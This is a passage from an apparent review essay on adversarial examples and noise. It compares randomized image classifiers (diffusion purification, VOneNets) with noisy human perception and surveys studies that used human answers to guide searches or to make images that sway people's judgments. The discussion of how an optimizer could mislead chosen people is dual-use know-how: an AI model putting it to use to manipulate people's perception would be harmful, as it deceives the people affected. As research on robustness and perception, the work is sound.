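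For randomized smoothing, this agrees with the pocket example, since averaging over a few fixed neighbours also blurs the response. Fixed noise loses the formal guarantee, because an attacker who knows the pattern could design a change for those particular copies. The gradient attacks failed to exploit this.

The evidence on diffusion-based purification has since changed. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker every random number that the defense would use. The two models tested this way lost most of their robustness, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the robustness came mainly from randomness. In a separate test where the attacker did not have these numbers, DiffPure kept 69% accuracy when the attacker used one gradient per step and 56% when the attacker averaged ten. A stronger attack in *ADBM* (2024),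 which used exact gradients and many more random draws, reduced accuracy to between 41% and 46%.

These results make the earlier figures look too high. A single known noise pattern should be easier to attack than the average over all patterns, so the 67% that Lucas and colleagues measured probably reflects a weak attack. Their 88% is also close to the 89% accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured for DiffPure on unaltered pictures, which suggests that the attack on the random version had little effect.

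But an attack that uses the defence's own random numbers does not test the average response either, because it can exploit errors that occur only with those numbers and that fresh noise may remove. The heavily averaged attack in *ADBM* is a better test, particularly because more steps and draws did not make it more successful. Its results suggest that DiffPure's randomness had hidden many errors, but that its average response was still right for a large share of the attacked pictures.

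Even this may depend on the kind of change. *TARO* (2026) reports that standard diffusion-based purification had 0.0% accuracy under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes over large areas and does not limit how much each pixel can change. The test used only 64 pictures, in three trials. Independent noise on each pixel largely averages out over a large area, so it may do little to protect against smooth changes.

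Lucas and colleagues also suggest a direct way to check whether a defense has removed errors or only hidden them. An evaluator tests a grid of points in a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around a picture, then compares the errors with those that a gradient attack finds in the same slice. They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense without randomness that earlier work had already broken. Of the pictures for which any method found an error, the grid search found one for 95% and a single run of the gradient attack for only 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The defense had therefore left many errors in place but made them harder to find with gradients.

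### One mistake is enough

Someone who needs only one wrong answer can exploit noise without an optimizer by showing the same picture repeatedly. If a classifier labels the picture correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability of N correct answers in a row is p^N. A classifier with fixed noise gives the same answer each time, so repeating the picture doesn't help.

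Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, divided the results into groups, and took a majority vote in each group. When an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly, the random version was less robust than the fixed one at every group size they tried, including groups of 100.

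If a person misreads an image on 5% of showings, the chance of at least one error in 14 showings, which take about half a minute, is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. If an optimizer found a change that raised the error rate to 10%, seven showings would give about the same chance.

This applies only if the errors vary between showings of the same image. A person who always misreads the same one image in 20 also has a 5% error rate, but showing them any of the other 19 again would not produce an error. By the majority standard, an image that a person reads correctly 95% of the time is not an adversarial example.

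### Networks with noise like that of the visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues built image-recognition networks called VOneNets, with noise modelled on the brain. They replaced the first layers of ordinary networks with a simulation of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The simulation contains filters that respond to stripes of different widths and orientations, in proportions taken from measurements in monkeys.

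The simulation adds independent Gaussian noise to the output of each filter, with a variance equal to the filter's activity. Recordings from awake monkeys show roughly this relation. The researchers matched the average activity to what V1 cells produce in 25 milliseconds, about 0.32 electrical pulses. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the signal in a single unit. This is early noise in the sense of the pocket example, because it enters before the network recognizes objects.

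The V1 layers raised ResNet-50's average accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 16.4% to 51.1%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. Without noise, the V1 layers raised accuracy under attack to only about 20%. Adding noise to the first layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half the full improvement, so the filters and the noise worked better together than separately.

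The attacks did average over the noise, using ten gradients per step. The researchers also trained a network with noise, then switched the noise off during both the attack and the test. More than half of the improvement remained. Unpredictable answers cannot explain that part, because the network was no longer random. Training with noise had changed the fixed calculations in its later layers.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues examined how the noise helps while it is switched on in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021). They collected the V1 layers' noisy responses to original and slightly altered versions of the same picture, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of responses apart. When the alterations were small, the two sets overlapped so much that the classifier often failed. More noise increased this overlap, but it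 also made the responses to different categories overlap, which lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. The researchers found similar benefits in a network that recognizes spoken words, where a moderate amount of noise worked best.

This overlap limits how much a change can affect the average response. Suppose the best detector, given one noisy response, could tell the two versions of a picture apart only 55% of the time. The later layers receive only that response, so the change cannot alter the rate of any label by more than 10 percentage points. Averaging lets an attacker measure the shift precisely but does not enlarge it. The experiment does not prove that VOneNets have such a limit, because a linear classifier may miss differences that the later layers can use.

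The original attacks were weak. Those that limited the change to each pixel allowed at most 0.4% of its range. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) tested the V1 layers in a small network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 3.1% of that range. Both its gradient attack and its version of AutoAttack averaged over the noise. The table compares the V1 layers with other filters and with adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered by an attack.

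| Network | Unaltered pictures | Gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters and V1-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 filters, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters and V1-like noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Wavelet filters and Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.2) | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelet filters, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

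A defense should be judged by its result against the more successful attack. By that standard, the V1 network, which imitates the cortex, kept at most 9.5% accuracy, compared with 26.2% for adversarial training, even though it did slightly better against AutoAttack. Noise was necessary for robustness with both V1 filters and wavelet filters, which split a picture into patterns of different sizes, but it did almost nothing with random filters. Wavelet filters followed by plain Gaussian noise did better than the V1 network, but they considerably reduced ordinary accuracy.

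These figures are also upper limits, because Su and Kempe averaged only ten gradients per step, and thorough tests of some other randomized defenses have needed more. Later work on V1-like layers does not resolve this uncertainty, because both *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) and *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) removed the noise from their models.

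### Early and late noise in people

If a person's noise arose only at the decision stage, an optimizer would just have to collect more answers, but with noise in the eye or the early visual cortex, it might have to make larger changes to the picture.

The formula from the smoothing proof indicates how much protection early noise could give. Suppose that Gaussian noise of constant size enters early and that everything the brain later uses has passed through it. Let d′ measure how well the best possible reader of those noisy signals could distinguish the original picture from the altered one. If the person labels the original correctly with probability p, they label the altered version correctly with a probability of at least

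Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d′).

For a picture that a person gets right 99% of the time, the worst a barely detectable change with a d′ of 1 could do is lower accuracy to 91%, while a change with a d′ of 3 could lower it to 25%. Early noise could therefore protect people well against changes that are barely detectable from the early signals, but not against easily detectable ones.

Ordinary detection thresholds are not a direct substitute for this d′. A person may fail to report a change because of late noise or because they use the wrong features, even when the two pictures produce clearly different early signals. Another part of the brain, such as the part that recognizes objects, might still respond to the difference. Malo and colleagues estimated early noise separately, but their estimate depends on the visual processing they assumed, so it does not settle the value of d′ either.

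VOneNets suggest another way noise might protect people. A brain that has always learned from noisy signals may have learned to rely on features that survive the noise, as the later layers of those networks did. That would make people harder to mislead even on a showing where the noise happened to be small. But this is an analogy with artificial networks, and researchers can't test it by switching off the noise in a person, as they can in a network.

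## Searches and attacks that used human answers

Researchers can't eliminate a person's internal noise, but several groups have run searches that depend on human answers. Most of these groups were looking for something other than human mistakes. Researchers who want to mislead people have usually run the optimizer on artificial networks and shown people only the finished images.

### Choosing the closest pictures

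Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used people to guide an attack on a neural network. The goal was to find pictures that the network mislabels but that look as much as possible like the original. They had a person judge this resemblance, whereas attackers usually measure it with a formula, such as the sum of the changes to all the pixels, which can disagree with what people see.

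Their optimizer, an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, keeps a Gaussian distribution over possible changes to the picture. Each round has four steps:

1. The optimizer draws a set of altered pictures from the distribution.
2. It submits them to the network and blacks out any that still get the original label.
3. The person picks the few remaining pictures that look most like the original.
4. The optimizer moves the centre of the distribution towards those picks and reshapes it, so that similar changes become more likely.

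When the optimizer altered individual pixels, the person chose two of four pictures in each of 100 or 180 rounds. When it altered only the strength of red, green and blue, the person chose five of 20 pictures in each round, and three rounds were enough. There are six ways to choose two pictures from four, so 180 rounds provide at most as much information as 465 yes/no answers. The three rounds of colour changes provide at most as much as 42 such answers, but the optimizer had only three numbers to adjust.

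Salamati and colleagues do not describe repeating or averaging picks to deal with inconsistency. Their search could tolerate some inconsistency because they tested every candidate on the network, which always gives the same label to the same picture. A careless pick could make the final picture look less like the original, but the picture would still fool the network. The researchers themselves judged that the human-guided pictures looked better than those made with a formula, and they report no blind comparison.

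Twenty people took part in a test of whether people agree with each other. They saw ten sets of up to 20 pictures and chose the five closest to the original in each. On average, a person's choices differed from the group's average by 0.73 of a pick, while the formula's choices differed by 1.18. The figure of 0.73 would indicate good agreement if the sets were large. Random choices would differ by about 3.75 picks with 20 pictures, but by only 0.83 with six, and some sets may have been small because they contained only pictures that the network had mislabelled. The test did not measure internal noise, because nobody judged the same set twice.

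### Sampling with people

Markov chain Monte Carlo with People (MCMCP), which Sanborn and Griffiths introduced in 2008, uses inconsistent answers. A participant sees two stimuli, such as two colours, and picks the one that better fits a word such as "lavender". The next trial compares the winner with a randomly altered version of it. Over many trials, this chain of winners drifts towards colours that people associate with the word.

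Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, explain why noise does not ruin the search. In their model, each stimulus has a fixed value ℓ, which measures how well it fits the word. Each showing adds random noise to this value, and the participant picks the stimulus with the higher total. For one common choice of noise distribution, the probability of picking A over B is

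P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B))),

where γ is larger when the noise is smaller. In the long run, the chain visits each stimulus in proportion to e^(γℓ).

Suppose ℓ is the logarithm of how typical a colour is, and one colour is twice as typical of lavender as another. With γ = 1, people pick the more typical colour 67% of the time, and the chain visits it twice as often as the other. Doubling the noise lowers these figures to 59% and 1.4 times. More noise makes the chain wander further from the best colours, but it still visits them most. Some noise is useful because it lets the chain leave a fairly good colour and find a better one.

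Wandering is a disadvantage when the goal is to find the single best stimulus. Harrison and colleagues developed a faster method, Gibbs Sampling with People (GSP), in which the participant moves a slider that changes one dimension of the stimulus and stops where the stimulus best fits the word. In the next trial, the slider changes another dimension. Several people can set the slider for the same step, and the optimizer continues from the average of their settings.

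They compared the methods on eight colour words, using hue, saturation and lightness as the three dimensions. For each word, each method ran five chains of 30 steps, and each step in a chain came from different people.

| Method | Answers per step | Participants | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMCP | 1 | 57 | 1,200 |
| MCMCP, pooled | 10 | 302 | 12,000 |
| GSP | 1 | 53 | 1,200 |
| GSP, pooled | 10 | 312 | 12,000 |

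New participants then rated how well the colours matched the words. GSP did clearly better than MCMCP, even after allowing for the extra time that slider trials take. Pooling ten answers improved GSP further but MCMCP only slightly, because ten binary choices still decide only which of two colours the chain keeps.

For the same total participant time, GSP without pooling did better than pooled GSP over the first few steps, but pooled GSP overtook it later. We should expect this because each setting in GSP replaces the previous one, so a chain without pooling never becomes more precise than one person's setting. Averaging ten independent settings reduces the random error by a factor of about 3.2. Robbins and Monro's method gains precision without pooling because its steps shrink as the search goes on.

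Harrison and colleagues also used GSP to find pictures of faces that looked, for example, "serious" or "trustworthy". Participants adjusted only the ten main dimensions of variation in an image generator. For six such adjectives, 293 people gave five answers per step in 18 chains of 50 steps, or 4,500 answers in total. One pass through the ten dimensions, which took 50 answers per chain, was enough to produce faces that other people rated as good matches. This shows how much a search can gain from a small number of well-chosen dimensions.

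Memory of earlier stimuli could distort a long search on one person. An experiment on emotional speech used GSP to adjust seven properties of a recorded sentence, such as pitch and duration, to make it sound angry, happy or sad. In one version, each of 110 people completed two chains of 21 steps alone. In another, 57 people shared the chains, so nobody answered twice in the same one. The two versions gave similar results, which suggests that memory was not a serious problem in these short searches.

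Other studies have made the proposals more efficient. *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (2018) ran MCMCP on generated faces, with four chains for each of four categories, such as "happy". Thirty people preferred the average faces from these chains to averages from a method that showed unrelated random pairs. *PriorProbe* (2026), designed to measure how individuals interpret facial expressions, uses a neural network to propose only faces that are likely to show the target emotion, so participants don't have to judge faces that clearly don't show it.

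None of these searches was designed to make people mislabel a picture. An optimizer could use the same procedure to do that, with people choosing which of two slightly altered photographs of a dog looks more like a cat. But the changes that made a face look serious were large and visible, so we cannot tell from these experiments how many answers an optimizer would need to find a small change that misleads people.

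### Attacks built on networks

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once and then showed the photographs to 38 people. The changes were large for an adversarial attack, at about 12.5% of each pixel's range. People saw each photograph so briefly that they misidentified even some unaltered ones, which made small changes in accuracy easier to detect. For comparison, the researchers added the same changes upside down, which kept their strength but removed their effect on the networks.

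Each person did one or more of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. In 61 of the 91 combinations of person and task, accuracy was lower with the adversarial changes than with the upside-down ones. If the two kinds of change had the same effect, we would expect this in about half of the combinations. In the other 30, the person may have resisted the adversarial changes, but random variation in their answers could also explain the result.

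The researchers also showed people pictures of neither a cat nor a dog, such as an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog, and asked which of the two each picture showed. People chose the intended label more than half the time. This suggests that the changes did more than make the pictures harder to recognize.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that the adversarial changes in the 2018 experiment raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the control did (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was 0.66.

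They then tested much smaller changes, of about 0.8% to 6% of the pixel range, with no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. Because both versions showed the same object, participants could not use it to choose between them, and their choices started near 50% even though they could see the pictures clearly. This design avoids the problem that people's answers about clear photographs hardly ever change.

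In the most careful version of the experiment, the researchers altered one copy of a photograph towards one wrong category and the other copy towards a second. They asked some questions about each category, so a general preference for one copy could not explain the result. With the smallest changes, people chose the intended copy on 52% of trials. A network that they had not used to make the changes chose it on 85.3%.

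In the observer model, 52% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07, compared with 1.48 for 85.3%. The smallest changes therefore shifted people's evidence by about 7% of the standard deviation of their noise, assuming the shift was the same for every person and picture. The table gives the estimated number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect, ignoring differences between people.

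| Experiment | Size of effect | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brief exposure, large changes | 6.5 points more errors | Up to 930 per version |
| No time limit, large changes | 13.5% errors instead of 8.9% | 730 per version |
| Paired pictures, average over all sizes of change | 56% choose the intended copy | 540 |
| Paired pictures, smallest changes | 52% choose the intended copy | 4,900 |

Veerabadran and colleagues could detect the 2-point effect because 389 people each completed 96 trials, excluding a few attention checks, which gave about 37,000 answers. If the trials were evenly divided among the four sizes of change, about 9,300 answers were for the smallest. One person answering every two seconds would need more than five hours to give that many answers.

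Even this many answers were too few to show which individual pictures worked best. The experiment used about 1,500 pairs of pictures, so each pair received only about 24 answers, and the standard error of its score was about 10 percentage points. The researchers found that scores for most sets of pictures were compatible with a normal distribution, so they saw no sign that a few pictures caused the whole effect. But sampling error this large would make the scores look roughly normal anyway, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between pictures.

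The changes did not create adversarial examples by the majority standard. Participants made relatively few errors when asked directly what a single altered picture showed, even with changes of about 6%. They were still right on 86.5% of trials in a test with the larger changes from 2018 and no time limit. Some of the extra errors in that test may have occurred because the changes hid important parts of the picture.

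Some studies have found less agreement between people and networks. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (2019), Han, Yoon and colleagues showed altered pictures to 14 people for 300 milliseconds each and found no loss of accuracy. However, participants only had to notice whether a picture belonged to the same broad group, living or non-living, as the previous one. The researchers had altered every picture to make a network label it a gibbon, but half the pictures already showed human or animal faces, so seeing a trace of a gibbon in those would not have changed the right answer. The experiment also collected only about 1,300 answers per condition, so it could have missed a drop of one or two percentage points.

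*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* is more sceptical, reporting that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images and that agreement varied greatly between participants and pictures. People may guess from simple features such as colour, and agreement fell almost to chance when the experimenters controlled for the choice of pictures and the available answers. This objection is weaker for Veerabadran and colleagues' paired pictures, because each pair shows the same object in mostly the same colours.

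The choice of network also makes a large difference. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, changes designed on networks trained to resist small changes moved people towards the intended category, while those designed on ordinary networks did not. The successful changes worked from arbitrary starting pictures and could sometimes make one picture suggest two categories at once. The strongest effects came from changes with a Euclidean length of 30. With pixel values from 0 to 1, Veerabadran and colleagues' largest changes had a length of up to about 28. The total size of the change therefore probably does not explain why one effect was so much stronger than the other, although the tasks also differed.

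But a network trained to resist small changes is not a complete substitute for a person. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that such a network may still sort pictures differently from people.

### Paying for the noise once

When an optimizer searches on a model, the experimenter needs human answers only to fit the model and to test the result. Random errors in the answers used for fitting partly cancel, because every answer helps to estimate the same parameters.

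The model saves answers mainly when it is used for more than one search. In the earlier example with 50 features and a 10-point shift, the gradients for a 20-step search took about 8,200 answers. If the person's evidence is a weighted sum of the features, a model fitted to the same 8,200 answers would estimate the direction of the gradient with a C of about 0.93. This saves little for a single search, because many short steps also average out the noise. But ten separate searches would need about 82,000 answers, while all ten could use the same model without collecting any more.

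If the importance of a feature varies from picture to picture, the model needs more parameters and more answers. Internal noise limits the accuracy of even a perfect model, so low accuracy alone does not show that the model is poor.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) tried this approach with pictures on the border between two categories, such as a frog and a turtle. The researchers collected people's answers and adjusted a network to predict them. With natural images, adjusting the network to the group's answers improved its accuracy by about 4 percent, and adjusting it further to individuals added about 2 percent. They then used the individual models to make pictures meant to get different answers from particular pairs of participants. This is close to an attack on a chosen person, although a picture on the border is ambiguous from the start.

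A model's own mistakes, however, do not average out. An optimizer searches for pictures that produce an extreme response in the model, and it may find ones that exploit a flaw the person does not share. This may explain why the ordinary networks in the experiments above were so much easier to fool than people. An experimenter can reduce the problem by testing the first pictures on people, adding their answers to the data and refitting the model, but each round requires new human answers.

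Averaging over random variation can also make the pictures more reliable. Veerabadran and colleagues could not control their online participants' screens or viewing distance, so at every step their optimizer applied random rotations, shifts and changes of scale before computing the gradient. This method, called expectation over transformation, can account for variation that researchers know how to simulate, but not for unknown noise inside the brain.

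### Pooling people and asking for graded answers

An optimizer that combines answers from many people searches for weaknesses of the average observer. This works best when people make similar mistakes, as White and Burge's three observers did when judging depth. Veerabadran and colleagues found more direct evidence of shared weaknesses, because some of their altered pictures influenced separate groups of participants in the same direction.

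Even moderate agreement between people would be useful. If each person's gradient consists of a shared part and a perpendicular personal part of the same length, the personal parts cancel when the optimizer averages over many people. A step along the shared gradient then gives each person, on average, about 71% of the effect of an equal step along their own. If a thousand people each answered 100 questions, the optimizer would have 100,000 answers, and each person would work for at most a few minutes.

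Pooling participants' answers may miss a weakness that only one person has, and it could produce an average that describes nobody. If half the participants find a change catlike and the other half find it doglike, the pooled answers show no effect. Harrison and colleagues' model treats such disagreements as another source of noise, so it can't distinguish a divided group from a group of inconsistent people.

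An experimenter can also get more information from each answer by asking for a rating instead of a yes or no. In the observer model, a rating that revealed the decision variable exactly would carry about 1.6 times as much information as a yes/no answer for a picture at the border between yes and no, and about 14 times as much for a picture that gets a "yes" on 99% of showings. Ratings could therefore help most at the start of a search, when the picture is still clear and yes/no answers hardly change.

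Real ratings would provide less than this, because people add noise when they convert an impression into a number and may give every clear picture the highest rating. In *Consistency of perceptual response variability in size estimation and reproduction tasks* (2025), 180 people estimated the size of circles on a scale and also adjusted circles to match a given size. Overall uncertainty was almost the same for both methods, which suggests that much of it came from perception. But uncertainty grew faster with circle size when people used the scale, so an optimizer that relies on ratings needs to allow for noise that may differ between stimuli.

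### People compared with randomized classifiers

A person and a randomized classifier can produce the same pattern of inconsistent answers, but an attacker can do much more with the classifier.

| Resource | Randomized classifier | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through each noise draw | Available to an attacker with a copy, sometimes only approximately | Not available; a fitted model can approximate the average gradient |
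| Replay of the same draw | Possible on a copy, by fixing the random numbers | Possible only for external noise |
| Parallel copies | As many as the attacker's computers can run | None; other people respond differently |
| Independent repeats | Yes, if the defense draws fresh noise | Only partly, because of memory, habits and drift |
| Knowledge of the noise distribution | Exact, if the attacker knows the design | Estimated from experiments |
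| Number of queries | Often thousands to a million per picture | Roughly 1,800 an hour |

The lack of gradients is probably the greatest obstacle to a search on a person. An experimenter can average gradients only on a model of the person, so the success of an attack that uses them depends mainly on how closely the model resembles the person.

Without replay, the experimenter also can't fully cancel the noise when comparing two nearly identical pictures, even by showing them side by side. The optimizer therefore has to make larger changes to the pictures or collect more answers.

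Not knowing the noise distribution is a less serious problem than dependence between repeats. MCMCP and GSP work without an estimate of the distribution, and PopSkipJump estimates the noise during its search. Mixing the trials and spreading them over several sessions can reduce the dependence.

More answers can make up for some of these disadvantages. The 39 participants in the Dutch study of word recognition together gave about 1.1 million answers, roughly as many as PopSkipJump can need for one picture when the noise is high. At two seconds per answer, each participant's share would take almost 16 hours.
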